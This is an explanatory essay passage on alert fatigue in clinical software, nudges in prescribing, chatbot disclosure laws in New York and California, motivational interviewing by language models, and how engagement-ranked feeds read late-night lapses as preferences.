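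The 30% figure comes from comparing clinicians with one another, not from an experiment. Clinicians who see many reminders may differ in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for how ill their patients were. One result also went in the opposite direction, with clinicians who got more drug alerts accepting more of the reminders about recommended care. The researchers hadn't expected this and couldn't fully explain it.

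About 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of their drug alerts had already appeared for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower where the share of repeated reminders was five percentage points higher. Clinicians who had overridden a message once overrode its repeats 88% of the time for reminders and 99.9% of the time for drug alerts.

The bedtime assistant would assume that the clinicians had missed these alerts, but many had probably read them and disagreed. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, reports that hospital doctors override more than 90% of allergy alerts and judge most of those overrides appropriate. For example, if the record lists a penicillin allergy but the patient has since taken a related antibiotic without trouble, the doctor learns nothing from seeing the alert again.

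Information seems to have had slightly more effect on people who knew less. Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts more than four times as often as doctors did, though they still accepted fewer than one in a hundred. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology.

Alert fatigue could mean overload, where people have too much to sort through, or habituation, where they get used to a message and stop noticing it. Ancker and colleagues found evidence for overload but not for habituation. Of the six newly introduced reminders they followed, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop. It was for flu vaccines, and it probably became less useful as patients got vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are not many, though, and in an earlier study that the paper cites, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical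 trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The distinction matters because new wording might help against habituation but would do little about overload.

Timing adds to the problem. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One explained that they open a chart "with a very specific goal". Most of the reminders that Ancker and colleagues studied appeared at that moment.

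### When an adviser should hold something back

Removing a true and relevant alert can be the right thing to do, even though a doctor who doesn't need it can ignore it. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei showed this in *Attention Management* (2020), using a model in which a well-meaning adviser provides information to a rationally inattentive person and cares only about how good that person's decisions are, not about the effort they take. Full information is guaranteed to be best only when there is a single issue. With several issues, the adviser can sometimes improve the decisions by withholding information about one so that the person attends to another.

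Suppose the software shows a doctor two alerts, one that a new drug may interact with an old one and another that the patient is due for a routine blood test. Checking the interaction means searching through old notes, while ordering the test takes a few clicks. Doing both in a short visit takes more effort than doing them separately, because the doctor has to rush.

| What the doctor deals with | Benefit to the patient | Effort | Benefit minus effort |
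|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood test only | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Interaction only | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Both | 16 | 14 | 2 |

If the software shows both alerts, the doctor orders the blood test but doesn't check the interaction, and the patient gains 6. If it hides the blood test alert, the doctor checks the interaction and the patient gains 10. Hiding the alert helps the patient even though this doctor cares about the patient and isn't tempted by anything.

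The result depends on the two tasks taking more effort together than the sum of their separate efforts. If doing both took an effort of only 9, the sum of 2 and 7, the doctor would do both, and hiding either alert would hurt the patient. The improvement also leaves the doctor worse off, since benefit minus effort falls from 4 to 3.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, work out exactly what a teacher should withhold from a student preparing for an exam. Every statement on the exam is true, false or uncertain. The student answers each with a number from −1 for false to 1 for true, with 0 for uncertain, and loses points equal to the square of the distance from the correct answer. A number κ sets how much effort attention takes, much as λ does in the bedtime example. Suppose κ is 1 and the three answers are equally common.

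If the teacher explains everything, the student learns only whether each statement leans true or false. They answer ⅔ or −⅔ without working out which statements are uncertain, and lose an average of 0.22 points per question. If the teacher instead reveals which statements are false but doesn't separate the true ones from the uncertain ones, the student learns this perfectly, answers −1 to the false statements and ½ to the rest, and loses only 0.17. The teacher isn't deceiving the student, who knows what is being left out. But the student's effort rises from 0.22 to 0.33, so a student who counted effort as well as points would prefer the full explanation.

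Withholding helps only when attention takes a moderate amount of effort. In this example, the teacher should explain everything if κ is 0.5 or less, and nothing gets through if κ is above 2. The theory also gives the bedtime assistant no reason to hide facts from a user who is merely inattentive, because that user faces only one issue, whether sleep or watching is better tonight.

However, the model assumes that people can ignore unwanted information without effort, which isn't true of a pop-up that they have to read and dismiss. Lipnowski and colleagues contrast their model with one by Bloedel and Segal, in which it takes effort to find out what the adviser's message says. That seems closer to the situation of a doctor facing a screen of alerts, or of someone looking for the important sentence in a long chatbot answer.

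### Letting software choose the alerts

To manage a doctor's attention well, the software has to identify the most important warning for each patient. Older systems use fixed rules, for example raising an alert whenever two listed drugs appear together. Newer ones use machine learning to compare a prescription with the patient's record and with what doctors usually prescribe, and raise an alert only when something looks wrong.

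*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) describes one such system, MedGuard, which checked 438,596 prescriptions and raised an alert on 2.28% of them, or about 10,000. Doctors accepted 57% of the alerts, compared with between 4% and 54% for older rule-based systems. But the study can't show that patients were any safer, because it had no control group and accepting an alert sometimes meant only adding a missing diagnosis to the record.

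Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses a system called MedAware. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026), MedAware produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older software, but its alerts led to more than eight times as many prescription changes. The second figure is probably per alert. If so, doctors made only about a twelfth as many changes in total, which is an improvement only if the changes they no longer made were unimportant.

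A good filter can also find problems that the rules miss. At two medical centres in Boston, MedAware generated 10,668 alerts, 68% of which the existing system would not have raised. Reviewers judged about 80% of a random sample clinically valid. Still, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, describes the evidence for learned alert suppression as single-site feasibility studies.

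### Doctors who know the guidelines

Some prescribing mistakes have little to do with missing information. Antibiotics don't help against viruses, yet doctors often prescribe them for colds and other infections that don't need them. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol for a large trial, points out that most earlier attempts to change this habit assumed that doctors didn't know the guidelines. If they do know, teaching them the guidelines again may have little effect.

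Meeker and colleagues (2016) report the results of that trial, which involved 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*. All the clinicians received some education about the guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to none, some, or all of three methods for 18 months.

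One method showed alternative treatments on the screen when a doctor was about to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic. Another asked the doctor to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. The third sent doctors a monthly email on whether they were among the "top performers", those who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

Unnecessary prescribing fell by 11 percentage points in practices that used none of the methods. It fell by 7 points more with the required justification and by 5 points more with the emails. It also fell by 5 points more with suggested alternatives. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial doesn't show that alternatives are useless. A 2024 review, *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, likewise found better results when software required a justification than when it suggested alternatives.

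Both methods seem to work through doctors' self-image. A doctor who has to justify an antibiotic learns nothing new about antibiotics, but writing a weak excuse in the patient's record is embarrassing right away, while drug resistance is a distant harm that falls mostly on other people. The emails did contain new information, but it was about the doctor's standing among colleagues, not about medicine.

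Education may have contributed more than these comparisons suggest, because every practice received it and prescribing fell everywhere. In a smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, all the clinicians first completed an educational module. Their unnecessary prescribing for the main group of infections fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, and the pilot found no significant effect of any of the three methods. But the clinicians knew they were in a study, and neither trial had a group without education.

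Of the two more successful methods, the emails had the more lasting effect. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that in the year after the main trial ended, unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among doctors who no longer had to justify themselves, while the control group's rate fell from 14% to 12%. This reduced the difference between the two groups from about 8 percentage points to 2. Among doctors who no longer received the emails, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%. Perhaps the doctors who got emails had come to see themselves as careful prescribers, whereas the others had mainly been avoiding having to write a justification.

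### Changing the number on the form

Hospitals can also change the default that applies when a doctor does nothing. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) tested this with opioid painkillers at 32 primary care sites and 4 emergency departments in New York. The prescription form had usually suggested 30 tablets or left the number blank. At half the sites, chosen at random, they changed the default to 10 tablets, which doctors could overwrite.

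Over the next 18 months, the share of new prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38% to 54% at these sites, and from 28% to 36% at the others. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Bachhuber and colleagues attribute 7.6 percentage points of the increase to the new default. They estimate that it cut the average prescription by about two tablets. The effect did not fade, and the share of small prescriptions rose slightly after the first six months.

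That is a modest change, partly because many doctors were already prescribing small amounts. After a month, patients had received fewer tablets in total, but the reduction in the total dose was no longer statistically significant. The new default also increased repeat prescriptions and emergency visits for the more tightly controlled opioids, such as oxycodone, relative to its effect for other opioids. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that 10 tablets were too few for some patients.

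Rearranging a form doesn't always work. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026) examines a trial of six tools designed to discourage overtreatment of older people with diabetes. One put the recommended drugs at the top of the list. In a pilot at two clinics, adherence to the guideline rose by about 5 percentage points, but the full trial found no effect.

### Telling people that a chatbot isn't human

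Chatbot companies and lawmakers have begun to use repeated messages too. They are mainly concerned about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner and which some people talk to for hours. Two American states now require reminders that the companion isn't human.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a lasting human-like relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes customer service systems and those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so a general assistant may fall outside it. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) covers the notice.

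California's governor approved Senate Bill 243, *Companion chatbots*, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It focuses more on children. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22602* sets the rules for users the company knows are minors, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the rule for everyone else.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| First notice that the chatbot isn't human | Every user, at the start of an interaction, but at most once a day | Known minors, and other users if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human |
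| Repeated notice | Every user, at least every three hours in a continuing interaction | Known minors, at least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Private lawsuits allowed |

The enforcement rules come from a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Another firm, Manatt, gives New York's maximum penalty as $15,000 a day in *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. In June 2026, the New York State Senate's page *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) still listed November 2025 as the date of the latest revision.

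Neither law requires nearly as many messages as doctors receive. A New Yorker who talks to a companion for two hours every evening gets one notice a day and never reaches the three-hour reminder. An adult in California who knows that the companion is software may get none.

OpenAI added its own reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. Its announcement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, described them as gentle messages during long sessions that encourage people to take a break. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how they appear, but gave no figures on whether they shorten sessions or make anyone feel better.

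### What the reminders are supposed to do

Some supporters of notices that an AI companion isn't human defend them as interruptions, though they look like a remedy for ignorance. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York lawmaker Alex Bores says people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it like a human anyway. He hopes the reminder will interrupt that process before they become attached. The state's summary, reprinted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use".

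On this view, the interruption matters more than the fact, as may have been true of the phone pop-ups that worked. But someone talking to a companion chatbot about being lonely may react to an interruption quite differently from someone scrolling through videos.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that mandatory reminders will do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Someone who turned to a chatbot because they have nobody else may also feel worse each time a message points out that it isn't a person. The university's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* adds that reminders are probably less risky in calmer conversations. A three-hour timer goes off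 regardless of how the conversation is going, just as the hospital reminders appeared whenever someone opened a chart.

Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose last message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. This shows how seriously some users take their separation from the companion, but it is one case and doesn't show that a reminder played any part.

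The researchers' paper, published in February 2026, is an opinion article, not a trial. They don't claim to know how often reminders hurt people, or whether reminders hurt more people than they help. They call for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026). Until someone tests reminders on companion chatbot users, the claims that they reduce harm and that they cause it both rest mostly on argument.

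### Honesty as a separate reason

A company may owe its users the truth about whether they are talking to a chatbot, even if knowing doesn't change how long they talk. Someone who believes a person is answering may therefore share secrets, send money or turn down time with other people. Telling them the truth is justified even if it upsets them, and doesn't require evidence from a trial. California's rule for adults follows this reasoning closely, because it applies only where a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human.

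The argument is much stronger for the first notice than for later ones. A user who read at six o'clock that the companion is software usually hasn't forgotten it by nine. Bores could reply that people can know a fact and still lose sight of it, but that claim about how reminders affect people needs evidence. Honesty also doesn't require interrupting a conversation about loneliness, because a permanent label at the top of the screen would keep the fact in view.

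Researchers could test the repeated notices by randomly assigning users of companion chatbots to get the three-hour message, a pause of the same length with no message, or neither. They could then record how long users keep talking and how they feel the next day. If the silent pause shortened conversations as much as the message and upset fewer people, lawmakers could require a break without making companies repeatedly tell lonely users something they already know.

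## Chatbot coaches: advice for people who are not ready to act

Counsellors who treat drinking and smoking avoided needless reminders long before any state required chatbots to send them. Many practise motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for "the common problem of ambivalence about change". SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government treatment manual, quotes this definition at the start of its chapter on the method.

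Ambivalent people want to change and also have reasons not to. *Motivational Interviewing*, a training handout (Kraybill, 2025), gives the example of someone who knows they would feel better if they exercised more, "but it's so hard". The bedtime user who answers a long explanation with "Yes, I know, I'll be wrecked tomorrow" is in much the same position.

### The righting reflex

Miller and Rollnick coined the term "righting reflex" for a helper's automatic urge to spot a problem and solve it for the other person. The urge is well meant, but Psychwire's *The Righting Reflex* warns that it can work against the change the helper wants.

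Suppose a doctor learns that a patient smokes and starts listing the dangers. The patient already has reasons to quit and reasons to keep smoking. Because the doctor is arguing for quitting, the patient defends smoking in their own words: work is stressful, they would put on weight, their grandfather smoked until he was ninety. UNC School of Medicine describes this as the clinician arguing for change while the client argues against it. Unsolicited advice can also provoke reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom to decide.

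A motivational interviewer tries to get the client to make the case for change. Practitioners call a client's statements in favour of changing "change talk" and statements in favour of carrying on "sustain talk". The interviewer asks open questions, such as what an ordinary morning would be like after more sleep, and reflects the answers back. They discuss plans only after the client has given their own reasons for changing.

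Motivational interviewing seems to help. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found the method better than no treatment for alcohol, tobacco and cannabis use. But the paper adds that most trials never checked whether the counsellors were practising it properly, so it is hard to say which part of it works.

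The warning about the righting reflex applies to advice nobody asked for. Most people who open a chatbot have a question, and someone who asks how nicotine patches work should get an answer. But people also ask practical questions before they have decided to do anything.

### Users who haven't decided

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Study: Large language models can't effectively recognize users' motivation* describes a 2024 study in which Michelle Bak and Jessie Chin tested whether chatbots could tell how ready a user was to change. They wrote 25 scenarios about exercise, diet, mental health, cancer screening and other health needs, covering five stages of motivation. In order, the stages are resistance to change or not seeing a problem, ambivalence, an intention to act with some small steps, a change already under way, and a change that has lasted six months.

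ChatGPT, Google Bard and Llama 2 gave relevant information to users who had committed to a goal. They failed to recognise users who were hesitant or ambivalent, and didn't offer them what might have helped them become ready to act. Chin attributes this to people wording their questions in much the same way at every stage of readiness. Someone may ask how to start running on the day they buy running shoes, or two years earlier.

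In the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *New study shows LLMs respond differently based on user's motivation*, Bak gives the example of a person with diabetes who resists exercise despite a doctor's recommendation. She thinks a chatbot should make this person more aware of healthy habits, engage them emotionally, and help them see how their habits affect people around them. Much of that is also information, so Bak and Chin's complaint is that the chatbots chose the wrong facts for the user's stage. A motivational interviewer might worry that a lecture on the harms of sitting would set off the righting reflex too.

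The chatbots' advice to people who were already changing also had gaps. They suggested replacing the bad habit with a better one and finding support from others, but did not mention rewarding oneself or removing temptations from one's surroundings. They would suggest that the bedtime user tell a friend about the plan, but would not suggest charging the phone in the kitchen. This was a serious omission, because changing what is within reach is among the better-supported methods in the studies of phone use. Newer models have since replaced all three chatbots, so these results describe an early generation.

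Bak, Chin and two colleagues then built a chatbot specifically for ambivalent people, described in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025). They took an open-source model and, without changing its internal settings, gave it instructions to act as a motivational interviewer, background material on diet and stages of change, and sample exchanges based on real counselling sessions. In one sample, a client keeps grabbing sugary cereal because there is no time to prepare anything else. The counsellor praises the client's self-awareness and asks what small step would put better food within reach in the morning.

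After people talked to this chatbot, CounselLLM, their intention to immediately change their diet rose significantly, while their knowledge and perceptions stayed the same. This counts against the view that people fail to change because they lack facts, but it isn't decisive. A conversation can bring a known fact to mind without adding a new one, and the theory of rational inattention allows for that. Intentions also predict behaviour poorly, as the retirement seminars showed.

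### Talking more than listening

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) studied how chatbots handle longer conversations with people in distress. The researchers created seven simulated help-seekers with different personalities, each of whom had just learned that a close relative had dementia. Each help-seeker had one conversation with each of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek V3.2, for a total of 28, and another AI model rated the results.

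| Model | Words from the chatbot per word from the help-seeker | Average words per chatbot turn | Times per conversation it offered solutions too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.8 | 276 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 313 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9 | 354 | 0.7 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.3 | 587 | 4.3 |

"Too early" here means before the chatbot had explored the person's situation. Acute stress makes it harder for people to take in anything new, so crisis workers listen and calm the person first. A reply of 300 words or more is a lot to read at such a moment. When Jha and colleagues recorded an addiction psychiatrist's sessions, patients typically said 1.8 words for each word from the psychiatrist, roughly the reverse of the proportion in the chatbot conversations.

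Three of the four, however, offered premature solutions only about once per conversation, which is too seldom to count as flooding. The rater recorded no case of a chatbot rushing past an emotional disclosure. The help-seekers' distress also appeared to ease slightly with all four models, although Fonseca and colleagues caution that one language model may have been mirroring the tone of another. They used a single AI rater for these comparisons and did no repeat runs, and newer models have since replaced all four. The help-seekers had also just had terrible news rather than broken a resolution, so the study is evidence about long answers and early advice, but offers little evidence about how chatbots explain a lapse.

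A client who defends their habit is a closer match to the bedtime user. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) took moments when clients did this from a collection of 133 counselling transcripts and had three small open models write the counsellor's next reply. Motivational interviewers recognise two opposite mistakes in replying to such a client. The first, which Chen and colleagues call confrontation, is to argue, warn or give unasked advice. The second, capitulation, is to drop the subject of change to keep the client comfortable.

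The models confronted the client in 24% to 60% of their replies and capitulated in only 3% to 8.5%. These figures come from a setting that makes a model's replies more varied and brings out more failures. When one of the models, Qwen3-8B, always gave its most likely reply, it handled resistance well 85% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then trained the models to avoid confrontation. This made all three worse at keeping the goal in view and only two more respectful of the client's choices. In one transcript, a client says they don't drink a lot of beers in a row, just five or six over an evening. The original Qwen3-8B replied that this can still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about it. After the training, it told the client they had made a good point. The bedtime assistant makes the same two mistakes, first explaining more and more insistently and then deciding that the user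 doesn't mind late nights.

An AI judge scored all of these replies. Three people with counselling training checked a sample, and they often disagreed with one another about whether pushing a client counts as keeping the goal alive.

### Models that know the method

In the same study, Chen and colleagues found a much simpler remedy, which was to add an instruction to roll with resistance. Qwen3-8B could already do this but didn't by default. With the instruction, the judge preferred its new replies to its old ones 81% of the time on respect for the client, with no statistically significant loss on the goal.

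Jha and colleagues found something similar with ten larger models. They gave the models a detailed prompt about motivational interviewing and asked them to write the counsellor's side of 96 example interviews. Two raters scored the responses on a standard scale without knowing who had written them. All ten models showed fair to good competence overall, and none confronted a client or gave advice in a way that breaks the method's rules.

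The three best models then did the same with transcripts of 34 real sessions, and outscored the psychiatrist who had conducted them. Complex reflections, which add something to what the patient said, made up 39% of the psychiatrist's reflections and 96% of the models'. In a separate test, two other psychiatrists tried to tell human counselling from AI counselling and were right 56% of the time. They knew that two thirds of the examples came from AI, so answering "AI" every time would have been more accurate.

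The models still wrote much more, typically 27 to 46 words per reply compared with the psychiatrist's 7 in the real sessions. The larger problem is that the patients' lines were fixed. After each reply, the transcript continued with whatever the patient had said to the human psychiatrist, so a model's reply could not change how the patient responded. The benchmark shows that models can write good counselling replies, but not how those replies would affect a person.

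*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called Aimi in live conversations. Before each reply, Aimi checks which stage of the interview it has reached and plans its approach. Eighteen people talked to Aimi, a newly trained human coach and an older scripted chatbot. An expert rated Aimi about as highly as the human coach, though some participants found that it was long-winded and reflected their words back too often. But the participants were all playing the part of an inactive person, and two thirds of them actually got the recommended amount of exercise, so most had no inactive habit to defend.

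Simulated clients are cheaper than volunteers, but Shenoi and colleagues mention that they tend to act more rationally than people do. A simulated bedtime user might well be persuaded by the assistant's third explanation and go to bed. A company that tested an information-flooding assistant only on such users could wrongly conclude that it worked well.

Researchers can make simulated clients less cooperative. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a smoker who reveals at most one new motive or obstacle at a time, and only when the counsellor asks. The smoker also ends the conversation if the counsellor keeps pressing for a commitment too early. This is a stricter test of whether a chatbot follows motivational interviewing, but it can't show that the method is right about real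 smokers, because the researchers wrote the method's assumptions into the client.

### Better plans and weaker intentions

Even a chatbot that asks before it advises can put people off. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 543 people to one of five chatbots that helped them set a personal goal and plan a first action. The simplest sent two fixed messages about what makes a good goal and a good plan, and left people to write their own. The most elaborate, which ran on GPT-4o, led them through the process step by step, suggested examples, and asked follow-up questions whenever something was missing, such as a date.

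The elaborate chatbot produced much better goals and plans on paper. On a scale from 0 to 4, independent raters gave the goals an average of 3.6 for specificity, compared with 2.2 for the simple chatbot. The averages for plan quality were 3.2 and 0.9. Yet people who had used the elaborate chatbot reported a weaker intention to carry out their plan, by about half of the typical spread in people's answers. Their commitment to the goal was also slightly lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

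Schimpf and colleagues offer several explanations. A detailed plan makes the effort easier to see, and a goal that a chatbot has revised three times may no longer feel like the person's own. People may also have been tired of answering questions. The drop isn't necessarily bad, because someone who becomes less keen on running a marathon after working out what the training involves may have learned something useful. The researchers didn't follow up with participants, so the specific plans may still have led to more action than the vague ones.

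For someone who had already weighed the drawbacks, though, a weaker intention would be a loss. An employee who means to claim the full employer match needs to send in a form. A conversation that improves their plan but weakens their intention could leave them worse off than two plain messages would.

### Why chatbots explain so much

The bedtime assistant keeps explaining because it assumes the user will act sensibly on whatever they have taken in. Real language models may make the same assumption. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how people had chosen between gambles in nearly 10,000 problems. For example, someone might choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so a person who cared only about the average would take it, but plenty of people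 prefer the safe $5.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it almost always predicted that people would choose the option with the higher average value. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that option, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what the humans had chosen.

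Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse step, from choices to preferences. They told the models which set of sweets somebody had picked over others, and asked how strongly this suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ratings agreed almost perfectly with those of human judges (a correlation of 0.97), because people also interpret one another's choices as if they were rational. So when the assistant infers "you don't seem to mind late nights", it makes a mistake that a human friend could make too, though the human judges in the doughnut-shop test avoided it by suspecting temptation.

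These models date from 2024, and later studies give a mixed picture. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions (2025)* had models play the participants in business experiments and found them more rational than people on average. In one forecasting task, the models overreacted less than people did to meaningless blips. But when the underlying trend was shifting, people reacted a little too weakly and the models even more weakly, so the models were further from the rational answer. *Sparks of Rationality (2026)* reports that newer reasoning models maximise expected gains unless they have other instructions. That result concerns the models' own choices, and a model could maximise expected gains while correctly predicting that people won't. According to *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory (2026)*, a survey of such research, models range from human-like bias to economic rationality. They can be more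 impatient than people when choosing between rewards now and later.

None of this work shows that a model uses an attention-cost theory of its user. The gambles and sweets in these studies involve no temptation, and a model that overestimates how rational people are might not predict that one more reminder will get somebody to bed. Researchers could test this directly by describing a user who stays up on 73% of nights and has read, understood and agreed with three explanations, then asking a model how often the user will stay up next week. The bedtime assistant would say about 35%. If a model answered 73% and still wrote a fourth explanation, something other than an attention-cost theory would have to account for it.

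Training is one possible explanation for the long answers. Companies train chatbots partly on judgements of which of two answers is better, and Chen and colleagues note in passing that AI judges tend to reward longer ones. A model trained on such judgements could write at length without first assessing the user. Long answers also suit many questions, and detailed factual replies can even weaken conspiracy beliefs, so a habit that helps most users may carry over to those it doesn't help.

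But length and unasked advice seem to be separate faults. In the study of resistant clients, Qwen3-8B's replies averaged only about 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and training it to confront less barely changed their length. In Jha and colleagues' study, a good prompt got rid of the confrontation, but the models still wrote four to six times as much as the psychiatrist. Shorter answers alone would therefore not cure the righting reflex, since a reply as short as "You should put the phone away" can still give unasked advice.

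At eleven at night, a text-only chatbot can't lock the video app, fill in the pension form or turn the screen grey, so it responds with text whatever it concludes about the user. An assistant built on the same model but with access to the phone's settings could behave quite differently. The lack of access explains why the help comes as text better than it explains what the text says, because a chatbot needs no special access to suggest setting a lock at noon or keeping the charger in the kitchen. The three chatbots that Bak and Chin tested could have recommended removing temptations in a single sentence, but didn't.

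## Ranked feeds: when lapses are read as preferences

After enough failed explanations, the bedtime assistant tells its user, "You don't seem to mind late nights." Feeds that rank by engagement start from that conclusion. They predict which posts or videos somebody will click on, like, reply to or keep watching, and show those first. The ranking doesn't account for the user's bedtime, so it treats two hours of watching after midnight as a sign that the videos were good. The feed then shows more videos like them, whereas the assistant only turns off its reminders.

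### Two selves and one feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform that wants to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

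In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a reflective self and an impulsive self share one feed. The reflective self gets a value v from each video while it is still interested. By watching, it gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each video it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest it wants to leave, but each video has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, which moves on to the next video before the reflective self can decide. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

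The user stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and gains v − W from each. They then watch another p/(1 − p) videos that give them nothing and cost W each. This gives

videos per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the expected welfare is negative, the reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

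| Feed | q | p | Videos per visit | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| Slightly too moreish | 1/2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

People watch an average of three videos per visit on two of these feeds, but they get three times as much value from one as from the other. A platform that tracks only average visit length can't tell which of the two it has built. If it keeps increasing moreishness, visits get steadily longer until the user abruptly quits.

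Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be better, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that v = 2 + 2p. Welfare then rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to ½, and falls after that. But a platform that maximised viewing would raise p to about 0.84, where people watch 7.4 videos per visit and gain nothing.

The model assumes users correctly predict how a visit will go. A naive user, who expects to stop after two videos every time, would keep opening the app even if each visit left them worse off.

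### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get its late-night users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For about a week, the platform gave these clips a small boost in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed.

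*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, although only 18% of that group received a clip. Eight weeks later, it was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the feed had been showing some people too little celebrity content. When these people watched a film star tell them to go to bed, they gave the ranking system evidence that they liked film stars. The system then showed the group more entertainment. The share of videos about games rose by about 4%, and the share about books fell by about 2%.

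The effect is surprisingly large. It implies that people who saw a clip because of the boost nearly doubled their late-night use, even though the boost changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical day's feed. The clips may also have advertised celebrity videos, and a plain text reminder might not have had this effect.

Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between users and videos. That may be right, but they measured use, not whether people were glad of it. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, late-night use would have risen whether the feed had become interesting for longer or merely more moreish.

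### What the ranking selects and what users say they want

To find out which it is, researchers can ask users about individual posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, to show what the feed would contain without the ranking. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said for each whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

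Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the ranking selected, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). But they liked the political tweets it selected less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility to the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

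The audit found a clear conflict between engagement and stated preference for political tweets, but not for the feed as a whole. The participants were paid online workers, younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated every tweet, whereas someone scrolling would skip many.

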